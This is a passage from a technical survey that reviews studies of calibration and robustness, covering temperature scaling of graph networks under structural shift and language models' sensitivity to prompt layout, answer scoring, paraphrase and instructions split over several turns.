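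The same study has direct evidence that a single temperature can hide errors related to degree. On a large graph of Reddit posts, with a network that learns how much weight to give each neighbour, a single temperature reduced ECE to 0.010, but the error was 0.032 when measured within groups of nodes of similar degree. HoTS did no better, at 0.012 and 0.035. An older method, which trains a second graph network to choose the temperatures, had errors of 0.005 and 0.007.

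Real graphs do not follow Bahi's lemma exactly. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhance GNNs with Reliable Confidence Estimation via Adversarial Calibration Learning*, examined a network of medical papers on which a graph classifier was underconfident overall. Among the quarter of papers with the most links, its most confident predictions were overconfident. The calibration methods they tried raised confidence everywhere, which made this overconfidence worse. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *WATS*, also found underconfidence mainly at nodes with few links, to an extent that varied between graphs. The lemma implies the reverse, with well-linked nodes underconfident. It assumes that all nodes have the same homophily and that their neighbours are independent, and well-linked nodes in real graphs may violate both assumptions. Degree therefore affects calibration, but multiplying the slope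 by $d_t/d_s$ is not a reliable correction outside the lemma's model.

Bahi tested separate temperatures in a simulation that added strong feature noise to a random half of the nodes. They barely improved the detection of wrong predictions, which Bahi treats as support for the single temperature. But the theorem covers shifts that affect all nodes equally, and this noise affected only half of them. Separate temperatures should help in this case, so the result mainly shows that the signals used to set them were too weak.

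### Whether the content stays fixed

A structural shift that moves a graph's links leaves the content unchanged in the sense that every node keeps its correct label. But links are also evidence about labels, and homophily determines how strong that evidence is. If a node's only known neighbour belongs to class $+1$, the odds that the node does too are 4 to 1 at homophily 0.8 and 1.5 to 1 at 0.6. The same neighbourhood should therefore lead a classifier to different confidence in its prediction at each level, and even an ideal classifier would make more mistakes at 0.6. By contrast, replacing a dash with a colon in a prompt doesn't change the evidence for the answer.

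In *Structural Alignment Improves Graph Test-Time Adaptation*, Hsu, Liu and colleagues (2025) use the term "conditional structure shift" for a change in how links depend on labels. In one of their examples, from the Large Hadron Collider, a classifier decides whether a particle came from the main collision or from one of many simultaneous ones. The graph links particles that are close together. When the number of simultaneous collisions rises, a particle from the main collision has more neighbours from other collisions, though its own origin is the same. A model trained with 30 other collisions and tested with 140 had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of only 19 out of 100.

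Their repair changes the predictions, which a temperature cannot do. It gives more weight to messages between classes that are linked less often than in training, and less weight to messages between classes that are linked more often, so that the mixture of classes resembles the one in training. This and some further adjustments raised the score to 37. One of those adjustments depends on a node's degree, because a different number of neighbours changes the ratio of signal to noise even when the mixture of classes is right.

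### Testing the formula

The formula is accurate in simulation. Bahi varied source homophily, target homophily and signal-to-noise ratio, and compared the predicted temperature with the one that worked best on labelled target data. The two correlated at 0.99, with an average difference of 0.11. With source homophily at 0.8, ECE rose from 0.004 to 0.25 as target homophily moved away from that value, and the correct temperature brought ECE back to 0.02 or less. These simulated graphs obey the formula's assumptions, so the agreement confirms the algebra and shows that about 20 neighbours are enough for the bell-curve approximation to hold, but it cannot show that real graphs behave the same way.

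Bahi also derives an upper bound on ECE, $\tfrac14|\kappa-1|$ times the average size of the logits, and suggests using it as a warning before anyone has target labels. The bound can be very loose. In the worked example with 20 neighbours, it is 0.79, while the actual error is 0.17.

Bahi's tests beyond simulation used five graphs from *A critical look at the evaluation of GNNs under heterophily* (Platonov, Kuznedelev and colleagues, 2023), with average degrees from 2.9 to 88. The classifier was a logistic regression on features averaged over neighbourhoods of several sizes, which is close to the classifier in the theory.

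Only one of these tests changed the links. Bahi rewired a growing share of the links at random, and rewiring 75% of them in a graph called Minesweeper raised ECE from 0.07 to 0.14. A temperature fitted with target labels kept ECE at 0.03 or below on all five graphs. Bahi attributes the effect of rewiring to changes in homophily, but Minesweeper is a poor example of this. Although Bahi lists it among the real graphs, it is an artificial grid in which a random 20% of the cells contain mines. Two randomly chosen cells belong to the same class with probability $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$, which is already the graph's homophily. Random rewiring should leave homophily almost unchanged, so the formula predicts little effect.

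A more likely cause is that rewiring changes what the features mean. For half the cells, the features give the number of mines in the neighbouring cells. After rewiring, a cell has different neighbours, whose counts do not cover it. That would change the content more than a shift in homophily would.

Randomly changing links doesn't always harm calibration either. Tae and colleagues added or removed links at random and refitted a single temperature using labels from the altered graph. At a rate of 50%, ECE rose from 0.034 to 0.042 on a citation network, but fell from 0.126 to 0.033 on a network of Wikipedia pages.

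The other main test on Bahi's five graphs added noise to the features but did not change the links. The table compares four treatments by ECE.

| Graph | Homophily | No correction | STAC | Temperature from source labels | Temperature from target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words in an article | 0.05 | 0.145 | 0.200 | 0.206 | 0.022 |
| Amazon products | 0.38 | 0.085 | 0.432 | 0.075 | 0.024 |
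| Crowd workers | 0.59 | 0.132 | 0.168 | 0.052 | 0.015 |
| Minesweeper | 0.68 | 0.123 | 0.128 | 0.072 | 0.020 |
| Users of a question site | 0.84 | 0.024 | 0.028 | 0.006 | 0.007 |

The last column shows that a single temperature was enough to correct the pooled error on every graph. This did not necessarily make the predictions useful, since accuracy under noise was only 38% on the Amazon products. Bahi also did not report the error separately for nodes with many links and nodes with few, where the theory predicts that one temperature should not be enough.

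The theory also explains why a temperature fitted on source labels is unreliable. Fitting it sets the slope to 1 on the source graph. Collecting more source labels doesn't help, because they contain no information about the target's homophily or noise. A more flexible calibrator, with its own temperature for each node, has the same problem if it learns those temperatures from the source. The source temperature still improved calibration on four of the five graphs, because the uncorrected classifier was badly scaled, but on the words it was worse than no correction. Its remaining error was clearly larger than that of the target temperature on four graphs.

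### Estimating accuracy without labels

If every node has the same positive slope, the correct temperature is the one at which average confidence equals accuracy. An operator who knew the target accuracy could therefore find this temperature without any further labels. Bahi built STAC (Structure-aware Test-time Adaptive Calibration) on this idea. STAC estimates accuracy in two ways, takes the lower estimate, and chooses the temperature that makes average confidence match it.

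The first estimate of target accuracy is the share of predictions on the target graph whose confidence is above a threshold. The threshold is chosen so that the share of predictions above it on the source graph equals the accuracy there. The second estimate comes from running the classifier several times with small changes to the features and links and measuring how often the predictions agree.

STAC worked fairly well in simulation. Under one feature shift it lowered ECE from 0.203 to 0.100, compared with 0.191 for a source temperature and 0.024 for a target temperature. On all five graphs in the table, however, it was worse than no correction. For the Amazon products, it estimated an accuracy of 81% when the true figure was 38%, then raised average confidence to match the estimate. The resulting ECE of 0.432 almost exactly equals the 43-point error in the estimate. Because STAC matches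 average confidence to estimated accuracy, any error in the estimate carries over into calibration.

Both of STAC's estimates rely on relationships that a shift can break. The threshold works only if a given confidence level is about as trustworthy on the target as on the source, which is not the case when $\kappa$ changes. Agreement between runs measures how stable the predictions are, but a classifier can make the same mistakes in every run.

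In the two-class model, target graphs with homophily 0.6 and 0.4 produce exactly the same distribution of logits across all nodes. Swapping $h$ for $1-h$ reverses the sign of $m$ and leaves $s^2$ unchanged, so the two bell curves trade places. The threshold gives the same estimate for both graphs, and so does agreement under random changes. But with 20 neighbours per node, accuracy is 74% on one graph and 26% on the other.

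In this model, someone could distinguish the graphs by checking whether linked nodes have similar features, but only because the model specifies how features relate to classes. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove a general version of this limit. Without assumptions about the classifier, its accuracy on unlabelled target data can be determined only if the source data, the target inputs and the assumptions about the shift together determine how labels depend on inputs in the target data. No single method can therefore estimate accuracy under every kind of shift.

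Estimators designed for graphs make such assumptions too. *GNNEvaluator* (2023) trains an estimator on a constructed set of graphs to predict a fixed model's accuracy on unseen graphs. *Test-time GNN Model Evaluation on Dynamic Graphs* (2025) extends the approach to graphs that change over time, and assumes that the possible outputs stay the same. Bahi did not try either with STAC. They might do better than a threshold, but probably only if the constructed graphs contain shifts like the real one.

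Labelling a small random sample of target nodes avoids the problem. With 100 labels and a true accuracy of 38%, the estimate's standard error is about 5 percentage points, compared with STAC's error of 43 points.

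## Prompt layout and wording: effects on accuracy and confidence

Prompt layout is a stricter test than a graph's links, because it usually carries no evidence about the answer. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known early test of layout. It defines a small grammar for prompts. A basic field has a descriptor such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for the text. Spacing or a symbol joins the fields, and answer options have labels such as (A), [A] or Roman numerals. Two layouts are equivalent if they have the same fields in the same arrangement with the same descriptors. Only separators, spacing, capitals and option labels can differ, so these are exact changes.

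Sclar and colleagues applied the grammar to 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. Each prompt contained one or five solved examples, which stayed the same in every layout. For each task they drew ten layouts at random and estimated the spread, which is the best layout's accuracy minus the worst's. The median spread was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest, on LLaMA-2-13B, was 76. GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. The effect remained with larger models, more examples and training to follow instructions.

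How well a layout worked for one model also correlated only weakly with how well it worked for another. Sclar and colleagues looked at cases where one model beat another by at least 2 points, then switched both to a different layout. For LLaMA-2-13B and its 70B version, the order reversed by at least 2 points 14% of the time, and in 76% of these reversals both results were statistically significant. A benchmark with one fixed layout can therefore favour a model by accident. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) tested five newer models and likewise found that no format won consistently and that most differences between formats were within noise.

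### Newer models

*A single character can make or break your LLM evals* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) varied only the character that separates the solved examples in a prompt, using 30 different symbols. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many school and university subjects, the gap in accuracy between the best and worst separators was 16 to 29 points for four open models. For GPT-4o it was 46 points, from 78.6% with "@" to 33.0% with "?". But the question mark was an outlier. GPT-4o averaged 69.3% across all separators, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points, and the question mark alone accounts for more than half of the variance. The gap also depends on the test. For Llama-3.1-70B it was 40 points on a common-sense quiz and less than 3 on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions.

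To look for a mechanism, Su and colleagues used a task in which the model must find a key in a list of examples and return its value. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy ranged from 0% to 95% depending on the separator. The model's attention score for the right key (a measure of how much weight the model gives that part of the text) was 25% higher with a line break than with a space. This suggests that a poor separator makes the relevant example harder for the model to find, at least in this task.

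Naming the separator in the prompt raised Qwen2.5-7B's average MMLU accuracy from 49.7% to 63.9%, and the gains in other tests ranged from about 1.5 to 28 points. These are averages over separators, so they do not show how much the variation between separators shrank. Fine-tuning a model on varied separators did not help.

More recent commercial models seem less sensitive to layout but still sensitive to other changes of form. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 alongside open models. The table shows how many points of accuracy models lost under the most harmful change of each kind, averaged over six multiple-choice tests.

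| Model | Typos and other changes to words | Symbols or spaces around the prompt | Added persona, emotion or explanation | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Adding symbols around the prompt lowered the smallest model's score by 21.6 points and the two commercial models' scores by less than 2. Changing words lowered all five models' scores by similar amounts, though some of these changes delete or merge words and may make a question harder to read. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its losses may be larger than in ordinary use. Step-by-step reasoning made Claude Opus 4.5 more accurate but only slightly more robust: in a separate comparison on the most harmful word changes, it reduced the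 average loss from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

Romanou and colleagues also estimated how much of the variation in a model's results comes from form. Let $p_i$ be the share of versions of question $i$ that the model answers correctly. The variance of the right-or-wrong outcomes then splits into two parts:

$$\text{Var}(Y) = \text{Var}(p_i) + \text{average of } p_i(1-p_i).$$

The first part reflects differences in difficulty between questions, and the second reflects answers that change with the form. The second part made up about half of the variance for most open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. A small number of questions can produce a sizeable share. Suppose a model always answers 90% of questions correctly, never answers 4% correctly, and gets the remaining 6% right in half of their versions. Form then accounts for 23% of the variance, though it affects correctness on only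 6% of the questions. The estimates are also upper bounds, because each version ran only once and any randomness in the replies counts as an effect of form.

### How much comes from scoring

A scoring program can create differences in accuracy between layouts by failing to recognise correct answers. *Same Outputs, Different Scores* (2026) isolates this problem in tests that combine text and images. The study kept the models' replies identical and changed only how the program scored replies from which it could not extract an answer. Accuracy changed by up to 22 points, but stayed the same for three models that always replied with a clean letter.

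Mehta (2026), in *Format Sensitivity Index*, placed the same questions in five templates and measured the range of each model's accuracy, averaged over seven tasks. The range was 2 points for Qwen-2.5-72B and 76 for Phi-4. When a template asked for an answer in JSON, a format for structured data, Phi-4 usually added a formatting mark that the scorer couldn't handle. The scorer could read only 2.8% of Phi-4's replies to this template and counted 0.7% as correct. The templates also asked for different forms of output, and Mehta cut every reply off at 24 tokens, even though one template asked for reasoning before the answer. A low score may therefore be poor evidence that the model didn't know the answer.

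Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue more generally in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts is a product of rigid scoring. A common scoring method for multiple-choice tests takes the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as its answer. But a model that would have started its reply with "The correct answer is" may give every option label a tiny probability, and their order can be a poor guide to what it would have written.

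One study tested seven models with twelve templates that GPT-4o had paraphrased from the originals. On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% when answers were scored by probability, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judged the written replies instead, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. For four open models, the average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On mathematics problems, a rule-based scorer that recognised equivalent expressions was almost as stable as the judge.

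This weakens the evidence from Sclar and colleagues, whose main results also use the highest-ranked option. They found even larger spreads when they compared written replies with the expected answer, but that scoring was also rigid because it required an exact match at the start of the reply. However, Hua and colleagues did not rescore those replies, and their own templates changed the wording and the requested answer format, not just separators and spacing. It is therefore unknown how much of the 76-point spread would remain with better scoring.

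Judges are language models too, so they could introduce errors. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) presents a benchmark for how sensitive judges are to prompts. Replacing Gemini with GPT-4o-mini as the judge made little difference to the ARC-Challenge results, and human annotators largely agreed with the judge.

The human check also showed that average accuracy hides instability. For each of six question sets, annotators marked one model's answers to 50 questions under all twelve templates. Only 73% of the questions received the same verdict every time, ranging from 88% on a set of short factual questions to 52% on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. The model was therefore right under some templates and wrong under others on about a quarter of the questions, although Hua and colleagues present this result as evidence of stability. Gemma-2's overall accuracy on ARC-Challenge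 barely changed, even though 14% of its sampled questions changed verdict at least once, because the gains and losses nearly cancelled. Opposite calibration errors can cancel in a pooled ECE in much the same way.

Other work points to effects that scoring probably doesn't fully explain. *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) posed the same questions in four answer formats. Larger models were more robust, but they still answered clearly more questions correctly in at least one format than in all four. *Not as Sweet by Another Name* (2026) found that changing a document's file format while keeping its content identical often changed the decisions of document-processing systems.

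*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) examines how requests for structured output such as JSON affect accuracy. In open models, the request alone caused most of the loss, before any software enforced the format. Letting the model answer freely and reformatting the answer afterwards recovered most of the lost accuracy. Most recent closed models lost little or nothing.

### Confidence when the wording changes

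Xia and colleagues' titanium example showed confidence jumping between 0 and 1. To test how common such jumps are, they compared ten ways of measuring confidence on eleven models, using four sets of factual questions. The questions were short, single-turn and in English, so the results don't cover refusals of reworded harmful requests or confidence over several turns.

Besides robustness, which tests whether confidence stays the same when only the prompt changes, they define two scores that keep the prompt fixed and vary the answer. The researchers drew ten answers to each question at random and grouped them by meaning. Let $A$ be the largest group and $B$ the smallest. Stability is 1 minus the standard deviation of confidence within $A$, averaged over questions. It is high when "Concave" and "Concave lens" receive similar confidence. Sensitivity is the average over questions of

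$$\bigl|D(A,B) - D(A,A)\bigr|,$$

where $D(A,B)$ is the average difference in confidence between an answer from $A$ and one from $B$, ignoring sign, and $D(A,A)$ is the same average within $A$. It is high when answers with different meanings receive different confidence.

A simulation explains why they wanted a score for sensitivity. Each question has a probability $p$ of a correct answer, with $p$ spread evenly between 0 and 1. An estimator knows $p$ but ignores the answer, so it reports $p$ for right and wrong answers alike. It is perfectly calibrated, because answers with 80% confidence come from questions that the model gets right 80% of the time. Its expected Brier score is

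$$\int_0^1 p(1-p)\,dp = \tfrac16 \approx 0.17.$$

Its AUROC is also good. Right answers come more often from easy questions, so $p$ has density $2p$ among right answers and $2(1-p)$ among wrong ones. The chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one is

$$\int_0^1 2p\,(2p-p^2)\,dp = \tfrac56 \approx 0.83.$$

Xia and colleagues obtained the same values, and an ECE of 0.01, in a simulation with 100,000 questions. But this estimator, which has a stability of 1 and a sensitivity of 0, can't help anyone choose between two answers to the same question.

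Real methods had a similar weakness. The table shows five of the ten, averaged over the models and the four question sets.

| Method | ECE | AUROC | Robustness | Stability | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.29 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.18 |
| P(True) | 0.28 | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.23 |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.06 |
| Classifier on internal state after the answer | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.18 |
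| Classifier on internal state after the question | 0.11 | 0.70 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Nine of the ten methods had a robustness of at least 0.93 on every question set, which counts against any general claim that layout or wording breaks confidence. But seven methods never exceeded a sensitivity of 0.08. The classifier in the last row, a real counterpart of the simulated estimator, has the lowest ECE in the table even though it makes its prediction before the answer exists.

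Verbalized confidence was the most robust method in the table but the worst calibrated. Across models and methods, robustness and sensitivity had a rank correlation of -0.47, so confidence that responded more to the answer also tended to vary more with the prompt.

An average can also hide rare, large jumps. A robustness of 0.986 for verbalized confidence corresponds to an average standard deviation of 0.014. The average would be the same if 2.8% of questions had a standard deviation of 0.5, as the titanium question did, and the rest did not vary.

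High sensitivity is not necessarily good either, because the score ignores whether the answers are correct. When asked which type of lens is thicker at the edges than in the middle, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters gave 100% confidence for the wrong answer, "Convex", and 0% for the right one, "Concave". Its stability and sensitivity on this question were both a perfect 1. Random variation can also raise sensitivity, because the formula discards the sign of the difference. In the simulation, an estimator that output 0 or 1 at random, with odds set by the question's difficulty, had a sensitivity of 0.18, and several real methods scored about the same or lower.

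### Answers that changed with the prompt

The robustness score has a larger gap because it compares confidence only between prompts whose answers mean the same as the default prompt's answer. If a new instruction changes the answer from one city to another, the score excludes that prompt for that question.

Changing the instruction often changed the models' answers. The share of the ten prompts that gave the same answer as the default prompt was 88% on TriviaQA, 86% on SciQ, 70% on Natural Questions and 64% on PopQA, the hardest set for the models. These shares count the default prompt itself. Among the nine alternatives, the answer changed about 14% of the time on TriviaQA and 40% of the time on PopQA. The models always chose their most probable next token, so the differences came from the instruction rather than from random sampling.

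A consistency test can reasonably exclude cases where rewording changes the answer, because confidence in a different answer may legitimately differ. But these cases matter for calibration. If a question has one correct answer and a model gives two incompatible answers under two wordings, each with 95% confidence, it is right at most half the time. A high robustness score shows that confidence changed little when the answer kept its meaning, but not whether confidence was appropriate when the answer changed.

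The same selection helps explain why verbalized confidence moved so little when the answer prompt changed. The model states its confidence in response to a second prompt, which is nearly identical whenever the model's answer is the same. Rewording this second prompt lowered robustness to 0.913. Five of its seven versions asked for a number and two offered a list of phrases.

Some of that drop may also come from scoring. Xia and colleagues converted the phrases into numbers, and the highest, "Almost Certain", became 0.95. A model that answered 100% to the five numerical requests and chose the top phrase in the other two would have a standard deviation of 0.023 without any real inconsistency. That is about a quarter of the shortfall from a perfect score of 1.

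### Sampling answers over paraphrases

Answers that change with the wording can be a sign that the model is uncertain. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, ask a model several paraphrases of a question, sample one or more answers to each, and treat disagreement among the answers as uncertainty. For example, if paraphrases of a question about a British prime minister produce four different names, uncertainty is high, even if the model confidently repeats one name whenever the wording stays the same.

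To measure disagreement, they represent each answer as a list of numbers, placing similar meanings close together. Suppose there are $n_p$ paraphrases with $n_s$ answers each. Let $y_{ij}$ be answer $j$ to paraphrase $i$, $\bar y_i$ the average for that paraphrase and $\bar y$ the overall average. The total spread of the answers is

$$\frac{1}{n_p n_s}\sum_{i,j}\|y_{ij}-\bar y\|^2 = \frac{1}{n_p n_s}\sum_{i,j}\|y_{ij}-\bar y_i\|^2 + \frac{1}{n_p}\sum_i\|\bar y_i-\bar y\|^2.$$

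The first term on the right is disagreement among answers to the same wording. The second is disagreement between wordings, which ordinary repeated sampling cannot measure.

Cox and colleagues tested this on 1,000 questions from each of two sets. The table compares twelve answers to a single wording with two answers to each of six paraphrases. The figures are AUROCs on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Model | Questions | One wording | Six paraphrases |
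|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | TriviaQA | 83.5 | 86.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | Natural Questions | 69.2 | 72.0 |
| Llama 2 Chat, 7B | TriviaQA | 79.2 | 83.6 |
| Llama 2 Chat, 7B | Natural Questions | 68.1 | 73.1 |
| Llama 2 Base, 7B | TriviaQA | 87.5 | 88.1 |
| Llama 2 Base, 7B | Natural Questions | 77.8 | 77.9 |

Paraphrasing improved the ranking of right and wrong answers for GPT-3.5 and the chat model without lowering accuracy. Raising the temperature, which makes sampling more random, improved the ranking but lowered accuracy. Cox and colleagues call their result better calibration, but they report only AUROC. Their uncertainty score is not a probability of being right, so it would have to be converted into one before calculating an ECE. The models are old, and the method depends on paraphrases that keep the meaning. If a paraphrase asks a slightly different question, disagreement between the answers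 no longer measures only the model's uncertainty.

The base model, which had no training as a chat assistant, gained almost nothing from paraphrases. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) offer a possible explanation in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They sampled answers to one prompt, grouped them by meaning and used the share of the largest group as confidence. By this measure, base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, while instruction tuning and step-by-step reasoning often broke the calibration. They theorise that training to predict text removes calibration errors that are easy to correct. If a base model gave 70% of its probability to answers that were right only 60% of the time, shifting some of that probability elsewhere would improve its predictions. Later training for a different goal may not preserve this calibration. If one wording already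 gives a base model a reasonable spread of answers, paraphrases add little.

Cox and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that the chat model is more sensitive to wording than the base model. They base this on the share of total disagreement among answers that lies between paraphrases. On TriviaQA, with two paraphrases per question and six answers per paraphrase, this share was 38% for the chat model and 34% for the base model. But their formula adds a small constant to the numerator and twice that constant to the denominator, so a question on which all twelve answers agree gets a share of 50%. A chat model that repeats its answers more often will have more such questions, which could account for some of the difference.

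The method requires six or twelve answers where an ordinary system produces one. It also needs a model to write the paraphrases and a way to compare the answers' meanings. This adds less work for someone who already samples repeatedly. On TriviaQA, six GPT-3.5 answers spread over six paraphrases gave an AUROC of 84.9, slightly better than the 83.5 from twelve answers to one wording.

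## The same information given over several turns or all at once

People often give a model an incomplete request and add the details later. By the last message, the model has the same information as if it had received one complete request, but with its own replies in between. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) measured how much this reduces accuracy.

Researchers used GPT-4o to split each of 600 complete instructions from existing benchmarks into pieces, then checked the pieces. One mathematics problem asks how long a boy needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the first message asks only how long it will be before he is ready for the snowball fight. Later messages give the rate at which he makes snowballs, the number he needs and the rate at which they melt.

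GPT-4o-mini played the user. At each turn it chose a piece that suited the conversation, reworded it and sent it to the model under test. A program scored each full answer the model gave, and the conversation ended when an answer was right or the pieces ran out. A model could therefore make several attempts at a split task but only one at a complete instruction, which favours the split version.

Splitting the information over several turns also changes its wording. To separate the two effects, Laban and Hayashi added a control that lists all the pieces as bullet points in a single prompt. The table shows GPT-4.1's scores out of 100.

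| Task | Complete instruction | Pieces joined in one prompt | Pieces over several turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Calls to software tools | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| School mathematics | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Captions for tables | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Summaries of documents | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

All 15 models did worse on every task when they received the information in pieces over several turns, with an average loss of 39%. When the same pieces were joined in one prompt, the models kept 95.1% of their performance, so rewording explains only a small part of the loss. The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 lost about as much as the others.

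The 39% is an average of relative losses, which gives more weight to tasks with low scores. GPT-4.1's fall from 26.5 to 13.3 on summaries counts for twice as much as its fall from 96.6 to 72.6 on Python functions. Its average relative loss was 38%, and its average absolute loss was 27 points.

### Ability and reliability

Laban and Hayashi ran each instruction ten times and divided the loss into a drop in *aptitude*, the 90th percentile of the ten scores, and a rise in *unreliability*, the distance between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%, so they conclude that the models mainly lost reliability.

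On tasks with only right and wrong answers, a lower success rate can produce both results, although their names suggest two separate faults. Suppose a model solves a problem in all ten runs when it gets the complete instruction, and in six of ten when it gets the instruction in pieces. The 90th percentile score stays at 100 and the 10th falls from 100 to 0. Aptitude is therefore unchanged and unreliability rises by 100 points, though the only change is that the success rate fell from 100% to 60%.

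The results mean that models can usually still solve a problem split over several turns in some runs. If a model had become unable to solve 40% of the problems and had stayed perfect on the rest, its average aptitude would have fallen to 60 and its unreliability would have stayed at 0.

Making the models less random helped only when they received everything at once. Setting GPT-4o's temperature to 0 reduced its unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8 points with complete instructions. In conversations, its unreliability stayed at about 30 points, even when the simulated user also ran at temperature 0. Laban and Hayashi suggest that one different token in an early turn can change everything that follows.

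In a smaller test with 31 instructions, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini became much less reliable when an instruction came in two pieces instead of one, but dividing it further, into as many as eight, made little additional difference.

### Newer models

The effect persists in models from 2026. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, repeated the test on the same six kinds of task. The average gap between complete and split instructions was 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 16.4 for Grok 4.5, 19.3 for GPT-4o, 21.1 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 22.4 for Qwen3-14B. Newer models seem to have smaller gaps, but the test had also changed. GPT-4o's gap works out at 28 points in the original study, so differences in the set-up, such as a temperature of 0 and a slightly different set of instructions, can shift the result by as much as the choice of model.

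Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, found much larger losses on the four tasks with right and wrong answers. When the instructions were split over several turns, DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking's average score fell from 94.7% to 60.8%. GPT-5.2's fell from a reported 92.7% to 48.5%, although the four task scores behind the 92.7% figure average 91.1%. The much older GPT-4o-mini scored higher than GPT-5.2 with split instructions, at 53.6%.

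### Explanations and repairs

Laban and Hayashi trace the losses to models that answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions and then build on their own mistakes. One of their experiments suggests that the earlier conversation does harm. Ending each conversation with a message that repeated all the pieces raised GPT-4o's average over four tasks from 59.1 to 76.6, but GPT-4o scored 90.9 when it received the joined pieces without the earlier conversation. The last message has the same content in both cases, so the conversation must account for the remaining 14 points.

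Li and colleagues tested whether the model's own replies caused the lower scores on split instructions. They took finished conversations, replaced every reply except the last with "Acknowledged", and had the model write the last one again. The average score rose only from 0.550 to 0.577, about a seventh of the average gap between complete and split instructions. Scores rose by 0.223 on tool calls but fell by 0.133 on code, perhaps because the replaced replies had contained useful drafts.

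On tasks with right and wrong answers, the replacement turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Some of these results would have changed anyway, because a model's answers can vary between runs. Li and colleagues checked this on 40 conversations with Qwen3-14B. Neutral replies raised the score by 0.358 more than a plain rerun did. The effect is large, but it comes from one model and a selected set of conversations.

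Liu and colleagues argue that models misjudge what the user means, for instance by treating a new detail as approval of their previous answer. To fix this, they have a second model read the whole conversation and rewrite it as one complete request, which the first model then answers. The second model follows a few general rules that another model derived from five example conversations per task. Rewriting raised GPT-5.2's average score from 48.5% to 72.6% and DeepSeek's from 60.8% to 81.9%. It raised GPT-4o-mini's score by 20 points, compared with only 3 for a memory system that retrieves facts from earlier turns.

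They also argue that larger models cannot close the gap, because the conversation lacks information that the model needs. This may be true of many real conversations, but in this test the last message completes the information. Models do almost as well with the joined pieces as with the original instruction, and the success of the rewriting is further evidence that the information was there.

Training can also close most of the gap. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) first taught models to wait or ask when information was missing. They then trained each model so that the token probabilities it gave for an answer after a full conversation matched those the original model gave after the pieces joined into one prompt. This is a form of consistency training, which teaches a model to respond to an altered prompt as it responds to the plain one.

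On mathematics problems split over several turns, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 44.7% to 71.7%, about the same as the original model's 71.5% when given all the pieces at once. The first stage alone raised it to 55.6%. Across five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the method closed 75% to 100% of the gap between the two formats. No stronger model supplied the answers, so these models were already able to solve the problems.

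### Confidence as clues accumulate

None of these studies compared the models' confidence with their accuracy. The closest test is *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which used two guessing games. In GUESS, the model has to name a city, and in 20Q it has to name a thing from answers to yes-or-no questions.

To build the dialogues, the researchers had one language model give a clue at each turn while another guessed and judged whether other answers still fitted. A dialogue ended when the guess was right and no other answer seemed possible. They discarded dialogues that never reached that point, which left 1,625 turns about 223 cities and 1,848 turns about 226 things.

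They then showed these fixed dialogues to Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 72 billion. After each clue, the model made a guess and the researchers measured its confidence in that guess. Each later prompt contained the earlier clues but none of the model's earlier guesses.

Dialogues vary in length, so turn $i$ of a dialogue with $L$ turns has information level $i/L$. Zhang, Yang and colleagues sort all guesses into $B$ bins by this level and compute

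$$\text{InfoECE} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\bigl|\text{acc}_b-\text{conf}_b\bigr|,$$

where $\text{acc}_b$ and $\text{conf}_b$ are the accuracy and average confidence in bin $b$. Ordinary ECE groups answers by confidence, while InfoECE groups them by how much of the dialogue the model has seen. Like ordinary ECE, it can be perfect even when confidence does nothing to separate right guesses from wrong ones.

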